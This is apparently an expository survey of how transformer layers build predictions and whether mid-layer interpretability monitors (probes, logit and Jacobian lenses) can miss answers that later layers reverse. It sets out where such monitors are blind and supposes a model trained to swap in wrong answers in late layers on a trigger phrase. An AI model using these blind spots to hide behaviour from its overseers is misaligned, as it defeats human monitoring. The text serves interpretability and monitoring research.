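# Late-layer computation in transformers and whether behaviour can hide there

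## How layers build a prediction, and what a mid-layer monitor reads

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model passes a vector (a list of numbers) through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the studies below, has 32 layers. Researchers can inspect the vectors before the model has produced any text, and have built tools that check them for signs of a false statement or a coming mistake. Many of these tools read layers near the middle of the stack, partly because the signal is often clearest there. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues in which the middle layers of Llama-3-8B best separated true statements from false ones.

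A monitor that reads a middle layer does not cover the computation in later layers. Researchers disagree about what those layers do and whether they can determine a model's behaviour in ways the monitor would miss. Some think the answer is already fixed before the final layers run. Others think late layers can overturn the answer that was leading in earlier layers. A third group accepts that late changes happen but thinks they carry out decisions made earlier.

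In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked for the count. The model answered "8" on every run. Venkatesh also trained a probe, a small statistical model that reads a property from the internal vectors, at each layer. From layer 1 onward, the probes recovered the number of repeats with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.99. Around layers 8 to 11, or 50% to 69% of depth, they were off by only 0.09 to 0.25 of a word on average, so a monitor built on them would have reported ten. Then, at layer 14 (87.5%), a single component made "8" the top prediction, and it remained so in the later layers.

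The probe had only 13 prompts to learn from, one for each count from 3 to 15. Longer lists also make longer prompts, so the probe could have scored well by detecting length instead of the count. When Venkatesh converted the vector entering layer 14 into a prediction, the leading number was "12", which was neither the right answer nor the one the model gave. Two readings of the same run therefore disagreed before the supposed switch took place. To explain how that can happen, we need to follow the vector through the whole stack.

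### The path of one token

The position to follow is the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position. The model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector $h_0$ of fixed length (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). Layer $\ell$ then updates the running vector by addition:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_k a_{\ell,k} + m_\ell$$

Here $a_{\ell,k}$ is the output of the layer's $k$-th attention head and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a learned matrix and adds its output back. That output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so information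 from layer 2 can still be available at layer 30.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes

$$a = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 and set how much the head draws from each position up to and including its own, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form. In the counting prompt, heads have to bring information from the list to the final position, since the last token is the same whatever the count. The MLP works on one position at a time. In its simplest form,

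$$m = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}} h') = \sum_u n_u w_u$$

with $h'$ the stream after that layer's heads have added to it and $g$ a nonlinear function. Each $n_u$ is the activation of one neuron, and $w_u$ is the fixed vector which that neuron adds in proportion to its activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out these formulas in full. The versions here leave out a rescaling that modern models apply to the input of each block.

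After the last layer, $L$, comes the final normalization. In Llama models it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned constant:

$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the result into one score per token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

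$$z = W_U\, N(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token that leads its rival by 1.5 logits is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as likely.

### Which layers are late

The literature has no agreed meaning for "late", so papers that agree about what a layer does may still disagree about whether it is late. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research that compares the two halves of the stack and calls the second half the later layers. In a 32-layer model, that half begins at layer 17 (53% of depth). *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) focuses on late components in the last two layers, which would be layers 31 and 32 (97% and 100%). *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*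 (2026) counts the last 40% of layers as late. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) describes layer 18 of 32 (56%) as early in the network.

Layer numbers alone do not help much either. Layer 14 is near the end of the 16-layer model in the apple test but before the midpoint of a 32-layer model. Some authors also count from 0, so "layer 31" of 32 is the last layer in one paper and the second to last in another. Giving the percentage of depth along with the layer number and the total avoids most of this confusion. Unless a study defines the terms otherwise, late layers are the last third of the stack (layers 22 to 32 of 32) and final layers are roughly the last tenth (layers 30 to 32). An intermediate-layer monitor reads a layer before the last third.

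### Reading a prediction before the end

Since every layer adds to the same stream, it is possible to apply the last two steps of the model early. The logit lens does this:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, N(h_\ell)$$

The final vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add. The lens sets that remainder to zero, so its output is what the model would predict if the later layers contributed nothing. Curth and colleagues applied it to short family stories ending in a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word should name a relation. In all the models they tested, the lens gave most of its probability to words for family relations from around two-thirds of the way through the layers. The lens can show that an answer is already in the form the unembedding uses, but not that an answer is missing, because the information may be in the stream in some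 other form.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) also documents technical faults in the lens. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it strongly favoured some vocabulary items over others, with a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Part of the problem is that the lens sets the later layers' contribution to zero. If those layers always add roughly the same vector, the model may depend on it, and leaving it out gives the unembedding an input unlike any it received in training. The way the residual stream represents a feature also drifts from layer to layer.

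Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a learned correction, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\, N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions) between the lens's output and the model's final output, whether or not that final output is correct. A tuned lens can therefore show that the eventual output is predictable from layer $\ell$, but not that it is settled there, because the learned correction may substitute for computation that later layers still have to do. Curth and colleagues preferred the plain logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know how close the stream was to a readable answer at each layer, not what it would become after more processing.

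Direct logit attribution asks which components produced the final scores. Take two candidate answers, A and B, with unembedding rows $w_A$ and $w_B$. The gap between their logits is $(w_A - w_B)\cdot N(h_L)$. Because $h_L$ is a sum of component outputs, the gap is a sum too, provided the analyst holds the scale in the final normalization at its value from the actual run. Suppose that A is correct and that three components matter:

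| Component (invented example, 32 layers) | Contribution to A minus B | Running gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head, layer 20 (63%) | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| MLP, layer 24 (75%) | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| MLP, layer 31 (97%) | −1.0 | +1.5 |

The model outputs A, but with less confidence than it would have without layer 31. If layer 31 had contributed −3.0, the gap would have ended at −0.5 and the model would have output B, even though A was 2.5 logits ahead before that layer.

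The method counts only what a component sends straight to the unembedding. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the whole effect of a head's output $a$, leaving normalization aside, as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, a + W_U\, R(a)$$

where $R(a)$ is everything that later parts of the model compute after $a$ has entered the stream. Direct logit attribution measures the first term. It can establish which component wrote a score. It cannot say where the reason for that score arose, so the −1.0 at layer 31 might be that layer's own doing or the delivery of a signal from layer 15.

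### Changing the computation

These methods only observe a run. To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation replaces the component's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over another set of prompts (mean ablation). Venkatesh zero-ablated the MLP at layer 14 of 16, which the logit lens had identified as the source of "8". The model still answered "8" to the ten-apple prompt that opened the case. The MLP does play some part in the failure, because ablating it changed the answer for lists of 12 and 15 words from "8" to "16", which is also wrong.

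The result was stronger in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, which answered "14" to the same question. Zeroing the MLP at layer 26 (93%) moved the gap between the right and wrong answers by 2.25 logits in favour of the right answer, but the output was still "14". Replacing the MLP's output with its average over prompts that listed ten different words moved the gap by 3.75 logits and changed the output to "11". Whether the answer changed therefore depended on the replacement, much as Belrose and colleagues' point about zero would suggest. Ablation can show that an output depends on a component, given a particular replacement, but not that the decision originated there. A component may also contribute to the answer in the normal run even if ablating it changes nothing, since other components may be enough to produce the same answer.

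Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. Datta and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as one asking for the number of a's in "apple" and one asking for the number of p's. They saved a vector from the first run, inserted it at the same place in the second, and let the model continue. The measure of success is the share of the original preference that comes back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

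where $\Delta$ is the logit of the original prompt's correct answer minus the average logit of its main rivals. If $\Delta$ is 3 in the original run, −1 in the altered run and 2.2 after patching, recovery is 3.2 divided by 4, or 80%.

Of these tests, patching gives the most information about timing. Curth and colleagues point out that if patching the final position at some layer restores the original prediction, the information that distinguishes the two prompts has reached that position by that layer. Patching does not show how the vector encodes that information. The results also hold only for the contrast the researchers chose. Curth and colleagues had to restrict their analysis to stories in which the altered word changed the model's prediction, because otherwise there would be no change to reverse.

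The simplest intervention is early exit, which stops the model at an intermediate layer and uses a lens or similar readout to produce the answer. Comparing that answer with the full model's output tests, for each input, whether the skipped layers changed what the user would see. Even when the two match, the skipped layers may have changed the probabilities without changing the top token. A mismatch may mean that the skipped layers changed the answer, or only that the readout works badly at that depth.

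### What a probe measures

Most intermediate-layer monitors are probes. The usual kind is linear: it weights the entries of the residual stream, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for instance, uses one such probe per layer to judge whether each option in a multiple-choice question is correct. A probe that succeeds on examples held back from training establishes that the property, or something that goes along with it, is recoverable from the vector. It does not establish that the model uses the property.

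Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) measured this difference in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a wrong intermediate result earlier in the conversation. At the best layer, a linear probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random corrupted example above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best layers were within the range where monitors are usually placed, from 39% of depth in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B to 64% in the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. The same probe did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would recover from the planted error or give a wrong final answer.

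A successful probe also doesn't show what to change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compares two ways of finding a direction in the stream that distinguishes three kinds of failure on medical questions. The two directions differed considerably but classified the failures about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, against about 34% for a random control).

What a probe detects depends as much on its training labels as on the layer it reads. A probe can be trained to predict either the correct answer or the answer the model actually gives. The two kinds of probe agree when the model is right but can differ when it is wrong, which is the only time a monitor is needed. Venkatesh's probe was trained to predict the correct answer, the true number of words.

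### Three meanings of "hidden"

A claim that behaviour can hide from an intermediate-layer monitor may describe any of three situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The information may be absent at the monitored layer because the model has not computed it yet. This is clearest before the first layer. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the last token of the prompt was the same with or without a planted error, so its embedding was the same too, and the probe's AUROC at that point was exactly 0.5. One layer later it had risen by about 0.4. Absence is much harder to prove in deeper layers, since a probe may fail because it is the wrong kind of probe or is applied to the wrong token. Datta and colleagues could read letter counts from Qwen2.5-3B with more than 80% accuracy at the last token of the word being counted, but with less than 80% at the end of the prompt, where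 the model makes its prediction.

The information may also be present in a form that the monitor cannot read. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) studied counting in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, where probes recovered the correct count with an R² of up to 0.997. The logit lens, applied to the same vectors, gave the right number at most 23.4% of the time. At the final prompt position, its accuracy peaked at 41.6%, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. Garcia's explanation is that the directions that carry the count are almost perpendicular to the unembedding rows for digits (the absolute cosine between them never exceeded 0.032, close to the value for random directions), so the count barely affects the digits' scores. Retraining only the rows for the digits 1 to 9 supports this explanation, since it raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose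 among digits, but it did not improve freely generated answers. A monitor that uses the logit lens can therefore miss what a probe at the same layer would find.

The remaining possibility is that the monitor reads the vector correctly and later layers reverse the answer. The ten-apple prompt in Llama-3.2-3B is a better example than the one in the smaller model. The logit lens showed the correct "10" leading at layers 24 and 25 of 28 (86% and 89%), and the MLP at layer 26 replaced it with "14". The correct answer can remain in the stream after such a reversal. Venkatesh's probe still read the count at layer 26, with an R² of 0.95. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result at the last layer, where a probe recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of trials where the model answered incorrectly. Moving such a probe closer to the output would not expose the reversal,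 because it would still report the correct answer. A monitor would need to read the answer the model is about to give, at a layer after the change, or compare the probe's reading with the output.

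## The case that the choice is made before the final layers

The reversals in the apple test happened in small models that cannot count reliably. Some researchers expect such cases to be exceptions. They think a model's answer is usually fixed well before the end of the stack, and that the final layers convert it into the token for the right letter or word. If they are right, a monitor placed between the choice and the final layers would detect the same answer that the user receives.

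Multiple-choice questions are convenient for testing this because the analyst knows in advance which few tokens could be the answer and can follow each one from layer to layer.

### The layer at which answers settle

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, QASC requires the model to combine facts, MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, and SuperGPQA is at graduate level. At every layer the researchers applied the logit lens to the position just before the answer and ranked the four option letters by logit. They then took the letter the model finally chose and averaged its rank over the dataset. This average, $\bar r_\ell$, is 2.5 if the letter's place is random and 1 if the eventual answer leads on every question. The "hard decision layer" is the one where the average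 falls most steeply:

$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_{\ell}\right]$$

The published formula has its two terms reversed, which would pick out the steepest rise, but the text and results make clear that the steepest fall is intended. The table gives the share of questions on which the correct letter ranked first of the four.

| Model | Hard decision layer | CommonsenseQA: before, after, final layer | SuperGPQA: before, after, final layer |
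|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (56%); 23 (72%) on SuperGPQA | 0.24, 0.63, 0.80 | 0.29, 0.41, 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 0.45, 0.68, 0.76 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 0.26, 0.87, 0.86 | 0.24, 0.40, 0.41 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (80%); 33 (83%) on SuperGPQA | 0.30, 0.56, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.36, 0.41 |

(The paper describes the "after" figure in one place as an average over the hard decision layer and everything above it, and in another as the value at that layer alone.)

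Qwen fits this view closely. On CommonsenseQA, its eventual answer had an average rank of 1.01 at layer 25 (standard deviation 0.10), so it already ranked first on 99 of the 100 questions with eleven layers still to run. The layer was the same on all four datasets and when the researchers offered three or five options.

The evidence from Llama is much weaker. Its accuracy rose by a further 0.14 to 0.17 after the hard decision layer on three of the datasets, and Granite's rose by 0.16 on two. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's eventual answer had an average rank of 1.52 at layer 18, and the spread implies that another letter still ranked first on roughly a third of the questions, so it is hard to call that a decision. On SuperGPQA, the steepest fall came five layers later, and accuracy then dropped by 0.09 before the end. Each figure is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about 0.05,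 so the drop may be partly chance.

The definition also identifies a layer in any model, because every curve has a steepest step. Evidence for a commitment therefore has to come from the size of the fall and what happens after it.

Two further experiments complicate this case. When the researchers labelled the options with roman numerals, Qwen's steepest fall stayed at layer 25, but its accuracy on QASC rose from 0.57 at that layer to 0.77 at the end, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 with letters. The questions had not changed, so the late gain seems to come from dealing with the labels. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 extra questions from each dataset and concluded that the hard decision layer does not depend on fine-tuning. The layer stayed the same in seven of eight comparisons (Llama's layer on SuperGPQA moved from 23 to 18). But Llama's final accuracy on CommonsenseQA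 rose from 0.80 to 0.86 while its accuracy after layer 18 fell from 0.63 to 0.60, and MMLU-Pro shows the same pattern. On both datasets, Llama's gain from fine-tuning became visible only near the end of the stack.

The depth of the transition matters to a monitor as much as its sharpness. Layer 25 of 36 starts the last third of Qwen, and layer 32 of 40 is well inside the last third of Granite. Before those layers, accuracy from the letters was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The choice can therefore be made before the final layers but still too late for a monitor that reads the letters at intermediate layers.

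### Choosing an option before naming its letter

The model may choose an option before the answer letters show its choice. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* tests this in Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). The prompts list four options and end with "Answer: (". The researchers trained probes to identify the winning option from the line break after the last option and from the tokens of the answer prefix.

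At the line break, the probes identified the winning option in the middle layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the prefix, they did poorly until later layers. The researchers then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in order, and reused the probes without retraining. In the middle layers, the probe at the line break still predicted the winning option's position but no longer its letter. Near the output, the letter could be predicted but not the position. The models seem to select an option by its position first and match it to a letter later. This is the best support for the view, and it suggests that a hard decision layer at the final position may mark where the letter appears rather than where the choice is made.

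The causal evidence is weaker. Copying the winner signal at the line break from one run into another barely changed the answer, while copying it at the final "(" changed the answer strongly. The early signal therefore predicts the choice, but this experiment does not show that the signal controls it. The researchers had more success when they changed only the direction that marks an option as correct, at the line break after each option, and matched options between the two runs by letter. This restored 75% to 87% of the original answer's lost logit in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. Matching the options by content restored almost nothing.

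Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, place the choice later. They applied the tuned lens to four older models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. The valid options (A to D, or "positive" and "negative") rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking in the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them in the second half. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Pythia's leading option kept changing, and on a sentiment task the average ranking favoured "positive" up to the last layer.

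To check this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment prompt into an MMLU prompt. The model still answered with a letter if they copied it in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they copied it after the transition between phases. By then the vector determined which set of options the model would use. The test does not show when the model picked one of them.

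The two accounts may be compatible, since Gupta and colleagues followed only the answer position, where the winner also arrives late in the other study. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) found a similar division of labour in much simpler systems, small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The most abstract information about sentence structure was in the middle layers, while the second half of the network refined the token prediction.

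### The Jacobian lens and its three bands

The logit lens can often show what a model is working on before the model says it, but it becomes less reliable in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a third lens that corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer. It asks how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ would alter the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which they average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

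$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the token position and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then applies the usual last steps:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the vector unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer when a model was working through an unspoken intermediate step. The Jacobian lens instead lists words that the current vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. (Anthropic also uses it to audit models for concealed reasoning.)

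With this lens, Gurnee and colleagues divide the stack into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" band that begins at about 38% of depth, and a late "motor" band that begins at about 92%. Four statistics support the division:

- The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in most of the early layers, climbs slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few.
- Excess kurtosis, which is high when a few words stand out sharply from the rest, is near zero in the first third, then rises, and falls again close to the end.
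- The leading word tends to persist from one token to the next in the middle band. In the early and late bands it changes with each token.
- The directions that the lens assigns to vocabulary words occupy few dimensions of the stream early on. They spread out at the start of the middle band and again, less dramatically, at the start of the late one.

The bands describe Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper's default model. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so neighbouring readings are about four percentage points apart and "layer 92" means 92% of the way through the model. They note that the sampling makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) nevertheless applies the range to a different model. It uses layers 24 to 58 of 63 (38%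 to 92%) because of Gurnee and colleagues' result, but does not measure where the bands fall in that model.

One experiment comes close to showing that the model chooses an answer before outputting it. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens at the end of the middle band. When they swapped the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model's answer changed to rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the substitute into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials, so the later layers evidently used the substituted direction.

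Another prompt shows why the last band may still matter. Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the lens over a range of layers. In the final layers, "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying, replaced it. Gurnee and colleagues say that the last few layers select the output token as well as represent it. When the stream holds several possible outputs, the model has to select one, and their results don't rule out that part of this selection happens after 92% of depth.

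They also warn that the bands may partly be artifacts, since all four statistics come from the lens itself. For example, the early layers may look empty only because the lens fails there. To check the first boundary by other means, they blended the embeddings of two countries in a sentence in varying proportions. In early layers, the residual stream changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of depth it jumped to one country or the other. They report no comparable check for the boundary at 92%. Some agreement with the output is guaranteed near the end, because $J_\ell$ approaches the identity and the lens becomes the logit lens.

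### How early a model can stop

If the final layers only express a choice that has already been made, skipping them should have little effect on the output. Early-exit systems rely on this. A typical one stops at the first layer where the top token's probability passes a threshold. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) also uses this rule to protect models from misleading context.

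Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested early exit using information that would be unavailable in practice, namely how closely each layer's logits resembled the final ones. Their "oracle" stopped once the similarity reached a threshold, chosen for each model to skip the most layers while reducing accuracy by no more than 5%. Even with this advantage, Llama3-8B could skip only 0.18% of its layers on MMLU and 0.04% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The older Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% and 2.1%. The best result was 7.3%, for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU.

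Training appears to shift computation towards the later layers. Early in Pythia-12B's training, similarity to the final output rose steadily with depth, but in later checkpoints it stayed low through the middle layers and rose near the end. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning moved the match with the final output to even later layers. Larger models had more room for early exit by Wei and colleagues' own score, especially above 20 billion parameters.

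These results need not contradict the hard decision layer, even though Qwen3-4B had its answer ready at 69% of depth and the closely related Qwen3-8B could skip almost no layers, because the two studies measure different things. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compared only four letters with one another, and "B" can lead A, C and D while thousands of other tokens score higher still. Wei and colleagues tested whether the output was ready by requiring the scores of the whole vocabulary to resemble the final ones, which is a much stricter requirement.

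Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*, offer a way to tell whether a layer lacks the answer or holds it in a form that can't be read out directly. They stopped Qwen3-8B after layer 23 of 36 (64%) on 231 questions with fixed sets of allowed answers. Reading the answer out directly gave 36.8% accuracy, against 70.6% for the full model. They then trained a map from the layer-23 vectors to the format of a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and ran that model's last 13 layers on the result. Accuracy rose to 64.5%. The small model alone scored only 48.1%, so the large model's residual stream at layer 23 must have contained much of what the answer required, in a form that the large model's unembedding could not yet use.

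A learned rule for choosing when to hand over did better still. It stopped the large model at layer 25.8 of 36 (72%) on average and reached 71.9%, matching the full model's answer on 91% of questions. But the translation map can do some computation itself, and it was trained to match the full model's outputs. The experiment therefore shows that a small network can finish the work from that point, but it doesn't rule out that some work was left.

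The apparent settling point also depends on the method used to read the layers. In *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), the logit lens agreed with the model's top token over only the last 3% of layers in one setting and the last 11% in another, while the Jacobian lens agreed over the last 9% in both. The paper proposes a method that carries each vector through the model's real later layers before reading it. In one example, this method identified the final token eight layers before the logit lens and four before the Jacobian lens. It saves no computation, because it has to run those later layers, but it suggests that both lenses date decisions too late.

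### Whether harder inputs settle later

The layer at which a model settles on its answer to easy questions is a safe guide to monitor placement only if the model settles at the same depth on hard ones. Two studies from 2025 suggest that it does. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that the second half of the layers did not build further on intermediate results from the first half, and that the depth of processing did not change with the complexity of the input. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found that models used about the same amount of their depth for everyday language understanding, grade-school maths and high-school competition problems. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they came from. They may handle harder problems by writing more tokens, with the same amount of processing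 for each.

Curth and colleagues suspected that these measurements were too coarse, because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. They tested models on family stories in which the answer is a single word and difficulty is the number of relations the model has to combine. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer emerged several layers sooner for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference. Fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task made the difference clearer, but the models lost their general language ability. A lighter form of fine-tuning that changed only the attention parts preserved that ability and produced no such difference.

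Differences in how early tokens settle are easier to find. Gupta and colleagues observed that models predict function words and punctuation earlier than nouns and verbs, and that the first token of a multi-token fact such as "New York City" takes more layers to predict than the rest. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason at length. They call a token "deep-thinking" if the logit lens's prediction first comes close to the final one in the last 15% of the stack, which means layer 31 or later of 36 in GPT-OSS-120B. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled early. The tokens that matter most to a monitor, such as results after an equals sign and answers like "13" or "(D)", settled late, although "13" began to appear in earlier layers once the model had already written it.

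Responses with a larger share of these tokens also tended to be more accurate. The correlation averaged 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was negative in only two. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single responses. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the probability of the answer often rises sharply near the final layers, and more so in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model than in a 7-billion-parameter one. Removing the answer's direction from the larger model's residual stream changed whether its answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one logic task, and the effect was greatest in late layers. At least on reasoning tasks, the late layers seem to do more than express an answer chosen earlier.

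### Settled in practice and fixed in principle

Most of these methods could miss a late reversal. An average rank hides a few questions that go the other way. Chen and colleagues' measure records when a prediction first comes close to the final one, so it counts a token as settled from that point even if the prediction drifts away and later returns. Models also seem to drop some correct predictions in ordinary text. In a 12-layer model examined in *Darkness Visible* (2026), the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final accuracy was 39%. So for about 8% of tokens, the correct prediction ranked first at some layer but not at the end. Many of these may have been lucky early guesses at common words, which Gupta and colleagues found to dominate the first layers.

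The larger difficulty is that these are ordinary quiz questions, where there is no benefit in replacing a good answer. A stable ranking would be expected whether or not the later layers can change it. A model could have learned to replace correct answers with wrong ones in its last few layers whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. On 100 questions without the phrase, it could have the same hard decision layer as Qwen and the same stable ranking afterwards.

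## The case that late layers can overturn an answer

A prompt can make a model abandon a correct answer by including wrongly labelled examples or a user's mistaken opinion. Several research groups have run such prompts, read the leading answer at each layer, and found that the middle layers were right more often than the output. They take this as evidence that models work out the correct answer and then override it.

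To establish an override, an experiment has to show that the correct answer led and then lost its lead on the same question, and that computation in the later layers caused the change. Showing that a late layer lowers the correct answer's probability isn't enough, because that answer may still lead. On letter-counting prompts, Datta and colleagues found that the last layer's MLP suppressed about 7.5% of the correct count's probability, which could change the answer only if another answer was already close behind.

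### False examples

In the best-known experiment, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023, *Overthinking the Truth*) gave 11 models classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In one version, every example had the right label. In another, the labels were consistently wrong, with every positive review labelled "negative" and vice versa. The researchers used the logit lens to read an answer at each layer.

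Accuracy rose through the early layers with both true and false examples, then kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones. The two curves separated at about the same depth on almost every dataset. The split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J (46% and 50%), at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B (28%), and at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B (41% to 53%). Halawi and colleagues call the decline "overthinking", because the model would have done better by stopping sooner. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets for the full model and for a version without its later layers.

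| Model | Last layer kept | False labels: full model, cut model | True labels: full model, cut model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 (57%) | 37.4%, 47.7% | 65.5%, 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 (63%) | 42.0%, 44.6% | 54.2%, 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 (73%) | 45.2%, 46.1% | 61.7%, 62.2% |

GPT-J gives the clearest result. Its accuracy with false labels fell by ten points after layer 16, so at least one question in ten must have gone from right to wrong. The gains in the other two models are small relative to the standard error of about 1.5 points on each figure. But even the cut GPT-J did 16 points worse with false labels than with true ones, compared with 28 points for the full model, so more than half of the gap was already present at 57% of depth.

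When an answer is scored as correct at layer 16, the correct label may not have ranked first there. On a two-class task, the accuracy score treats the model's answer as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median for the dataset. This corrects for a model that favours one label throughout. The rise and fall in accuracy also depends on the prompt's format. The researchers tried 15 formats for one sentiment dataset, and accuracy rose and then fell in only ten of them.

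Whether the final answers were mistakes is also debatable. If every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative", a model that continues the pattern may be doing what the user wants. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing the two labels with "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the later layers, but stopping early no longer beat chance. So with the real words as labels, the middle layers were using the words' ordinary meanings. Random labels, which contain no rule for a model to learn, also lowered GPT-J's accuracy, by 15 points.

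### Heads that copy the false labels

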